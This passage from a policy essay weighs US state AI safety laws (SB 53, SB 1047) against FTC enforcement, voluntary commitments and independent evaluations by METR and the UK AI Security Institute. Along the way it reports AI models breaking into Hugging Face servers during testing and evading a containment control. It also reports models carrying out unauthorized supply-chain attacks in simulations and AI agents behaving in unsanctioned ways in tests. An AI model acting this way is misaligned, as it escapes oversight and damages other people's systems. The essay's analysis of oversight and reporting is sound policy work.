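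The act provides no money, and even the consortium depends on a later appropriation. As of early December 2026, the first thing due under these provisions is still a plan. A finished cluster would probably be more useful for testing existing models than for training new ones, since training even one frontier model would occupy a very large cluster for months. Donations from AI companies would help fund the cluster, but they would also give researchers a reason to soften their criticism of those companies.

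### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and by September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project said the company had not done so for its new Astra models. The Midas Project had supported SB 53 in the legislature, so it isn't neutral, and its claim is only an allegation. Still, it could make its case without a leak or subpoena by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, which is the kind of check a public framework is supposed to allow. The comparison gave the public some information about whether OpenAI keeps its commitments, but not about how likely Astra is to escape control.

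California has had to rely on its general investigative powers to look into the Hugging Face incident. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Officials may learn far more this way than they would have from a short incident report, but later and at greater expense.

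The best evidence about the quality of companies' own risk reports comes from Anthropic, which has shown confidential versions of its reports to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. These reports probably go beyond the summaries SB 53 requires, so using them to judge developers' self-reporting favors the developers.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of AI doing AI research, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the wording and detail of the questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's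 conclusion. But METR had also seen an internal review, some results of internal monitoring and five passages missing from the public version, whereas anyone with only the public report had to accept a poorly supported conclusion on trust.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report leave readers with different impressions of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was considerable but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

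METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A true statement that risk was low could therefore break the law if it misled readers by omitting that the models may have crossed the threshold, though a company could answer that it had summarised an uncertain estimate reasonably and in good faith.

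### An evaluator inside a company

METR then tried to measure the acceleration for itself. It sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

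METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

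Outside researchers can't find out which explanation is right, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

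The public therefore has an expert estimate with error bars, but no one else can reproduce it. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, and acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Its estimate is still much better evidence than the company's one-line statement in August, because METR had no product to sell and published its uncertainty.

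Other METR projects have run into less secrecy. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what METR noted. For an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. The subject may explain the difference, because how fast a company's research is going, and why, is both evidence about risk and what a competitor would most like to know. As AI does more of the work of building AI, more of the evidence about safety will also be trade secrets.

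Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, not under any state law, and set the terms. The nearest legal equivalent is the Illinois audit that begins in 2028, but its auditors will check compliance with the state's rules, not how fast a company's research is progressing.

### A state that runs its own tests

A government can also test the models itself. Britain founded the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems.

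AISI's cyber tests show what such a body can publish. In an exercise called "The Last Ones", an AI agent tries to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also published how many times it ran each model and how much text the model could process in a run, so readers can judge how reliable the comparison is. Nobody can compare models this way when each company tests only its own model with its own methods.

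The institute also publishes findings unwelcome to particular companies. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software or suppliers it relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A developer might have published the same finding about its own model, but the institute had less to lose.

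Government testers also have accidents. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during an exercise that ran seven models a total of 122 times, and it published an account of the incident and a technical report. In October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Critics of state involvement can cite the incident as evidence that public laboratories can create the dangers they study. AISI's publications also give a fuller public account of an AI incident than any of the American state laws would require from a company.

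AISI can measure what a model does in a test, but finding out how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating requires access to the company's records. None of the three American state laws requires its agency to run its own tests, so what those agencies know will depend mainly on what developers tell them.

### Trade secrets and security

In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to making companies justify their redactions. They preferred that the law not require any disclosure of trade secrets or other confidential information. Companies need some such protection, because a firm that had to give its methods away would have less reason to invest in them. But the explanations protect readers, who could not tell an incomplete report from a complete one if companies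 could leave things out without saying so. Because METR could list what was missing from its assessment, the public at least knows that key measurements exist and that Anthropic has them.

The trade groups also warned that the state's files on internal risks would attract criminals and foreign spies, and that disclosure could "unintentionally make us less safe". A detailed account of how to get around a model's safeguards would help an attacker before the developer could repair them. The working group had already proposed publishing general facts about risks and giving details of specific weaknesses first to the people who can fix them. SB 53 comes fairly close to that, since companies can redact security-sensitive passages and the state gets only summaries of internal risk assessments. Files could still leak from the emergency office, but these limits reduce what a thief could find there.

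Legislators answered the worry about publicity by having the internal-use assessments sent to the state in confidence, and trade groups then complained that the state might not keep them safe. Satisfying both objections would leave only the developer to judge the evidence, because neither the public nor the state could hold it. A vetted evaluator with full access is a reasonable compromise, but the public then has to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator's continued access shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill.

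### What officials receive when they ask

Good evidence improves the rules only if it reaches the people who write them. American federal agencies seek it by inviting anyone to send written comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI that had led to a government response. Removing comments shorter than two pages, near-identical copies from mass campaigns, and other unsuitable files left 2,664. The researchers used a language model to pick out the citations and tested it on documents they had labelled by hand. It found about 90% of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82% of the sentences it picked did cite one.

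Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. The table applies Tran and colleagues' estimated ratios to a comment of typical length.

| Who commented | Sources cited per comment | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | – |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | no clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
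| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times as many |

The researchers wanted to test a fear about *information capture*, in which companies gain control over a regulator by overwhelming it with technical material. They found little sign that public comments alone have this effect. Commenters of all kinds commonly cited their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters did so at least once, and 38 of them, from businesses, universities, civil society and trade groups, made about 55% of these citations. About 42% of the research that commenters cited had not yet passed peer review. The share was 64% when businesses cited their own research and 38.5% when universities did, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

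Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses tend to act as "issue advocates", who press for one policy, while civil society groups behave more like "honest brokers", who widen the choice of policies. Citations are weak evidence for this, because a group can cite thirty papers that all favour its side, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. The businesses also include many companies that don't build frontier models. A developer's most valuable evidence is probably unpublished, so it could not appear in the study as a citation.

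Still, the findings give some support to a compulsory rule, because the companies with the most to tell officials don't seem to document their claims especially well when officials merely ask. The study can't show whether better documentation would change anything, because many of the consultations have not yet produced a regulation. The Hugging Face break-in probably did more than any other evidence to change California legislators' minds in 2026, and they learned about it from the two companies' announcements, not from SB 53's reporting system.

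## Whether existing law and voluntary commitments are enough

Hugging Face and OpenAI told the public about the July break-in, although SB 53 did not require either company to report it. If companies will voluntarily disclose an accident that serious, critics can reasonably ask what a safety law adds.

People who call a law unnecessary claim that courts, existing agencies or the companies' own promises would achieve the same results without it. Reading the statute can't show whether they would. A law can also be unnecessary without being harmful. If every bakery in a town already cleans its ovens each night, a by-law requiring clean ovens is unnecessary, but it hardly hurts anyone.

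The claim that existing law and voluntary commitments are enough also has to hold for the least careful company. If nine developers would test their models anyway and a tenth would not, a law that requires testing may still be worth having because of the tenth, even though it changes nothing for the other nine. The claim must also still hold when a careful company runs short of money or falls behind a rival.

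### Why critics think a new law adds nothing

Critics argue that existing law already covers the harm AI does. Negligence law requires a company to compensate people injured by its failure to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product may have to pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can show that the company was careless. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses to mislead customers or treat them unfairly. These laws don't need to mention AI to apply to it, just as laws against running people over don't need to mention electric cars.

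Critics add that the leading developers already publish safety frameworks, as the California and New York legislatures acknowledged. They also argue that the market rewards safety because customers and recruits avoid a company they don't trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House in September 2026 that "safety is how trust is earned".

Liability law, voluntary promises and market pressure support one another. If a company breaks a public promise, it may face penalties under consumer law, and if the courts are slow, customers may leave before a case is decided. Supporters of a new law therefore need to identify something that all three leave undone, not just a gap in liability law.

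The argument that new AI safety laws are unnecessary has powerful supporters. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety. The White House's proposed policy would create no new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

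The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a milder view. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) warns that members of the incoming Congress want "heavy-handed" regulation, which would have to survive a presidential veto, and recommends light-touch rules that deal with "core concerns". Londono is arguing for a limited law rather than none, and this position might even be compatible with a federal version of SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "very light-touch".

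### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, tested the first premise in practice in 2026. Without needing a new statute, it was already investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*).

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They request documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News. Twelve days later the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs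 testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC's investigative powers go well beyond SB 53 in some ways. A company can satisfy the California law's incident-reporting rule with a short plain statement, but the FTC can compel the company to hand over records and can question its executives under oath. The FTC can also ask about incidents in which nobody was hurt, most of which fall outside California's definition.

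The FTC can act only against practices that are "unfair or deceptive". Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. These definitions easily cover falsely advertising a chatbot as safe for children, but they are much harder to apply to a prototype that was not for sale and broke into another company's servers during a test.

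The rule against deception is also weak because a developer worried about the FTC could publish a vaguer safety framework, or none, and so have fewer promises to break. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though a vague one might still pass. State disclosure laws and federal consumer law may therefore work better together than either would alone, because the state laws require companies to make statements that the FTC can hold them to.

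Developers have no general duty to tell the FTC about accidents, so the agency also has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for. It keeps most of what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little unless it brings a case. For a first offence, the FTC normally seeks an order to stop, because it usually can't impose a fine. It can ask for penalties if the company later breaks the order.

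Whether the agency investigates depends largely on who runs it. Walker reports that its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leaders from smaller rivals. He has still pursued the investigation, but a different chair might never have opened it. California's attorney general has similar discretion over whether to seek penalties under SB 53, but the companies must submit their reports regardless of who holds the office.

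Other officials and private lawyers are also using existing law. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. Florida's attorney general had asked a court in September for a temporary injunction against the company. These cases are mostly about people who use a product, where existing law is strongest.

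A class action over the Hugging Face break-in is a harder test for existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in a San Francisco court, alleging that OpenAI broke a California statute on unauthorised access to computers. According to Duball, they also invoke the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its models acted autonomously. They would have had less reason to cite the new law if existing law were clearly enough.

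Anthropic, too, seems unsure what existing law requires. In its prospectus for investors, it warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. A company unsure of the law might take more care, but it still wouldn't know which precautions would be enough. Even under a clear liability rule, a company can't pay for more damage than it has money to cover.

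### The White House Accord

The clearest test of the second premise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signing for his company. The wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* commits each company to four layers of control:

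- internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same things;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date, according to the White House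 statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

The accord goes further than California on auditing. The Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, so if the companies keep their word, they will have hired auditors at least a year before any American state makes them. This is good evidence for the critics. But under the accord the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, while Illinois will require a published summary and a redacted copy of the report.

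The accord may also have changed little. Walker notes that the rules resemble what the companies were already doing, and Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, says the same of several practices. She adds that existing controls don't always work. OpenAI had a mechanism meant to keep the model behind the Hugging Face breach off the web, but the model got around it. A critic can't easily argue both that companies already had these controls and that they are enough.

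A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The company would be embarrassed and might lose favour in Washington. If it had publicly claimed to be complying, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, and investors who relied on it might sue. But a company that admitted on 1 January that it had not hired an auditor would probably have broken no law.

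The accord creates at most a moral obligation, and only for the companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed, and neither has any company that has yet to start training a frontier model. A statute that applies above a threshold automatically covers new companies that cross it.

The signatories don't describe the accord as sufficient. Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. The White House adviser David Sacks was more satisfied, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering turning the agreement into binding rules.

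Companies may make and keep promises partly because they expect legislators to step in if they don't. If so, the promises show what companies do under the threat of a law, and they might do less without that threat. Nobody can measure how much of the accord is due to that expectation, but the companies signed it during an FTC investigation and after three states had passed safety laws.

Within about ten days of the signing, the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to what Curi describes as Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. It announced an industry-wide mandate to notify the government of incidents immediately and repair the damage. As a White House body, the task force cannot itself fine companies that ignore the mandate. But the administration, which had just praised "tremendous self-policing," evidently did not want to let companies decide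 whether to report incidents.

The task force has not yet decided what more is needed. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends around mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, writes that the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

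### Whether companies have kept their word

The best example of restraint came on 28 September, the day before the accord, when OpenAI said it would halt the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had done poorly in safety tests. Withholding a finished product is expensive, and no official had ordered OpenAI to do it.

The example is less clear because SB 53 was in force. Releasing a model that failed OpenAI's tests might have breached the company's published framework and exposed it to a penalty. OpenAI was also under investigation, and reporters were asking about its earlier accidents. It may have stopped the release out of caution, fear of regulators, concern for its reputation or some mixture of these, and outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

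The next day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary of emails the newspaper had seen, executives called for faster testing of models, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Around the same time, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

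If the report is right, the people who knew most about the danger saw it in time, but the company's promises did not make executives listen to them. SB 53 might not have either, because it protects certain employees who raise an alarm but doesn't require executives to agree with them.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It let METR study its research from the inside when no law required it to, but it also cut back the assessment partway through and redacted key evidence. A company that grants access voluntarily can also restrict it when the subject becomes uncomfortable.

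Disclosure has been patchy across the industry. According to Walker, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents in late September, some of them undisclosed to the public. Many may turn out to be trivial. Even so, the number makes it harder to generalize from the Hugging Face case, where the victim had already published its own account and OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent for long.

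The week of the accord gives only modest support to the premise that the market rewards safety. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, within days of halting a model and months after the break-in. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, which also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Investors may have good reasons to pay such prices, including a belief that these companies handle risk better than others would. But shareholders lose no more than the price of their shares if a catastrophe happens, so a high valuation isn't a sign that the public is safe. Markets are probably better at punishing companies for chatbots that annoy customers than for exposing other people to a small risk of disaster.

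### What each duty in SB 53 added

Whether SB 53 is unnecessary depends on the provision, because some provisions required what leading companies already did, while others had no close equivalent.

| Duty | Before SB 53 | What the law changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Common among leading developers | Compulsory for all large developers, with set topics and a yearly review |
| Follow the framework | A promise | A legal duty with a civil penalty |
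| Publish a transparency report | Common, in the form of model cards of uneven depth | Compulsory by the time of release, with a minimum content |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Partly covered by consumer law | A specific ban, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No equivalent duty | New |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No equivalent duty | New |
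| Protect safety staff who speak up | Protection for employees who report a breach of the law | Protection also for reporting serious dangers that break no law; anonymous channels at large developers |

Critics come closest to being right about the requirement to publish frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and limit catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that did very little could comply by honestly saying so.

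The duty to follow the framework adds more. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over its Astra models, it could allege a breach of state law. Two years earlier, it could only have alleged a broken promise. OpenAI can still openly weaken its framework, but it can't lawfully ignore the one it has published.

Requiring transparency reports by law mainly improves their timing. A company that publishes voluntarily can release a model to the public a month before it publishes the risk assessment. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report before or at release, and again when they substantially modify the model. This matters most to people deciding whether to use a new model straight away.

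The ban on misleading statements overlaps with consumer law, but also covers people whom consumer law may miss. A false statement about the chance of losing control of a model could mislead legislators or neighbours who never bought anything. But a company that avoids misleading people by saying very little breaks neither law.

The whistleblower rules fill a more definite gap. California's Labor Code already barred employers from punishing or silencing employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation of the law. But rushing a safety test isn't necessarily illegal, so before SB 53, an engineer who warned that a lawful test was dangerous could not rely on that section. The new rules protect such warnings about catastrophic risk, but engineers outside the safety staff still have only the older protection.

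The duty to report incidents is also new, but it may add little. Few of the tens of thousands of potential incidents that companies were examining in September are likely to meet a definition that mostly requires death or injury. Critics can fairly argue that the government will probably learn more about the accidents of 2026 from the FTC's subpoenas than from California's reporting system. That weakness comes from the definition, which a legislature could widen.

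The summaries of internal-use risk are the hardest part of SB 53 to call unnecessary. Customers can't avoid a model they have never heard of, and nobody can sue over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone and is known only to the developer. The FTC could demand the same information, but only if it thought to ask and could connect the risk to consumers. The accord covers models in training, but the findings go to the company's board. Of these arrangements, only California's law requires developers to report the risk regularly to someone outside the company.

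Part of SB 53 could become redundant later. The law lets the emergency office designate sufficiently strict federal laws, regulations or guidance on incident reporting, and developers can then comply by following those. If the task force's mandate on incidents became a proper federal rule, California's separate incident report would be unnecessary in the sense critics mean. The accord could not replace that report because it doesn't require developers to report to any government.

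## The case that safety laws interfere with AI development

A law that requires only what companies already do interferes with them very little, so critics can't easily call the same duty both unnecessary and intrusive. Such a law does prevent companies from stopping later, which they may want to do. The complaint about interference is strongest when a law makes a developer act against its own judgment.

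In this dispute, a law interferes when it replaces a developer's judgment with the state's. Interference isn't wrong in itself. Speed limits replace drivers' judgment about how fast is safe, and few drivers want to abolish them. Whether interference is objectionable depends on how much the state takes over and whether it decides better than the developer would have.

| Grade | What the state decides | What the developer still decides | Example |
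|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | What the developer must tell the public or officials | Everything about the model itself | SB 53's transparency reports |
| Required procedures | Which precautions the developer must take | Whether the results are good enough | The Illinois audit |
| Approval before release | Whether anyone may use the model | What to build and when to apply | A licence, as for a new medicine |
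| Limits on development | How much research the developer may do, or how fast | How to use what is left | A cap on computing power for research |

The three enacted state laws stay within the first two rows. Going further was once less controversial. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, whereas the federal government now worries that overregulation will discourage AI development.

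### What SB 1047 would have required

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Under the July 2024 text, a developer had to do three main things before training began:

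- protect the model against theft and misuse;
- build the ability to shut it down promptly;
- write a safety protocol that named specific tests and the results that would count as passing, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The developer could not release the finished model or use it commercially if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause or enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Each year the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify under penalty of perjury that the company had complied. From 2028 an independent auditor would also check compliance every year.

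SB 1047 let developers judge a model's risk without an official's approval, though a court might later decide that they had judged badly. An earlier draft would have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before anyone could use a model, starting in 2028. The July amendments replaced that certificate with the yearly audit, which left the bill somewhere between the second and third rows of the table.

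A few duties had little to do with preventing catastrophes. For instance, developers and the operators of large computing clusters had to publish uniform price schedules and could not engage in "noncompetitive activity" when setting prices. Anyone who suspected that the state wanted to influence the AI business as well as its safety could cite that clause.

The bill's definition of an incident was broader than the one in SB 53. It covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours.

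### What officials know, and how fast rules age

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that legislators were writing engineering standards for a technology they didn't understand. They said officials learn about experiments months after developers run them, so any precautions officials wrote into law would suit that year's models, and companies would have to keep taking them even after better precautions existed. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it asked for amendments in July 2024. It thought the state should hold companies responsible for how well their own plans worked, rather than enforce particular precautions before any harm had happened, because best practice was still changing.

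Supporters can reply that officials' ignorance is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. A judge who has never performed an operation can still decide, with help from expert witnesses, whether a surgeon was careless. SB 1047 mostly took this approach. The developer chose its own tests, which had to give "reasonable assurance", defined in the text as less than certainty. The market-failure argument is that developers lack sufficient reason to act on what they know, so it doesn't assume that officials know more than developers either.

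The objection that safety laws become outdated is harder to answer. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and within a year its critics in the legislature wanted to change it. AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of California's newest bills by a writer who supports them. SB 1047 had tried to avoid this problem by letting a new agency update its threshold every year. Annual updates keep a rule current, but they also give officials more of the decision, which is what critics of state interference object to.

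### Rules on models and rules on uses

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, compared AI models with electric motors. The same motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody expects its maker to guarantee that no customer will build a bomb. Ng wanted legislators to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. Under a rule on the model, precautions against a few users burden everyone, including the student who wants help with an essay and the hospital that wants to summarise its records.

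Rules on how AI is used work well for banks and hospitals, which officials can find and which have reputations to lose, but badly against someone who wants to make a nerve agent, because that person is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by another prohibition. The developer may be the only law-abiding party able to stop them. SB 1047 also excluded harm from information available elsewhere, so a developer would not have had to keep its model from repeating what is in a chemistry textbook.

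Some dangers also arise without a user. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and no customer had asked them for anything. A law that regulated only applications would not have covered them. Ng's comparison with motors is therefore strongest for misuse of fairly harmless models and weakest for loss of control, because motors don't act on their own.

### Small firms and open models

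Some costs of obeying a law are the same for every company. Suppose lawyers, auditors and filings cost $2 million a year (an invented figure). A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.004% of it on these costs, and a company with $500 million would spend 0.4%, a hundred times the share. If the smaller company stops competing as a result, the law has protected the larger one from a competitor.

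Legislators usually answer this objection by setting thresholds. SB 1047 exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These thresholds exempt the typical start-up completely. They may deter a company just below a threshold from crossing it, though a company that can pay for a $100 million training run can presumably also pay for legal advice.

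Thresholds protected developers of *open models* less. These developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and alter them. SB 1047 made the original developer answer for altered copies too, as long as the person altering them used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for a covered model. Once a company has published its weights, it can't watch for misuse or cut off a user, as it could if it sold access to the model, so it would have had to foresee what strangers might do with a great deal of computing power.

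Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, raised a different worry in August 2024. She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer had to be able to switch it off. The July text largely met this objection, because the shutdown duty covered only the copies a developer controlled. The responsibility for altered copies was the more serious burden. Whether that burden was unfair depends on the risk. If anyone could cheaply strip the safeguards from a dangerous model, then publishing its weights would itself be the dangerous act, and a rule that made the developer hesitate would be working as intended.

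### Compelled statements and limits on code

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, courts have let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, but they are stricter when a company must give its opinion on a disputed matter. In September 2024, for example, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that part of a California social media law was probably unconstitutional. The law required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

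A safety framework falls between the two cases. A model's release date and test results are plain facts. But whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is among the most disputed questions in the field, and a developer that thinks such risks are science fiction might object to having to publish an essay on them. California could answer that SB 53 lets the developer say so, provided it isn't misleading anyone. The state also has a stronger reason to ask about biological weapons than about a platform's definition of hate speech. This defense seems likely to succeed for most of the report, though less surely for the passages that call for prediction.

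Limits on what a company may build or publish raise a separate free-speech problem. In 2000 another federal appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. That reasoning applies less clearly to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads to find out what the author thinks. Courts also allow the state to regulate what code does, as opposed to what it expresses, if the rule serves an important purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. An order not to publish a model's weights would still invite a lawsuit, and the developer would have a respectable argument.

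### The amendments, the veto and SB 53

SB 1047 divided people who agreed about much else. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would cover companies doing business in the state wherever they were based, so moving would not exempt them.

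The threat of perjury particularly alarmed opponents, who said that an engineer might go to prison for failing to predict a misuse. Perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. Still, the officer who signed had to describe the harms that the model might reasonably cause and the chance that the company's own protocol was inadequate, and lawyers would have been nervous about letting a client sign such a statement.

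Wiener made several concessions in August. He replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, and dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could no longer seek civil penalties before a harm or an imminent threat. Anyone who spent less than $10 million altering an existing model would not have a developer's duties. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain.

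| July 2024 text | What Newsom received | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | Kept | None |
| No release at unreasonable risk | Kept | None, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Yearly independent audit | Kept | None |
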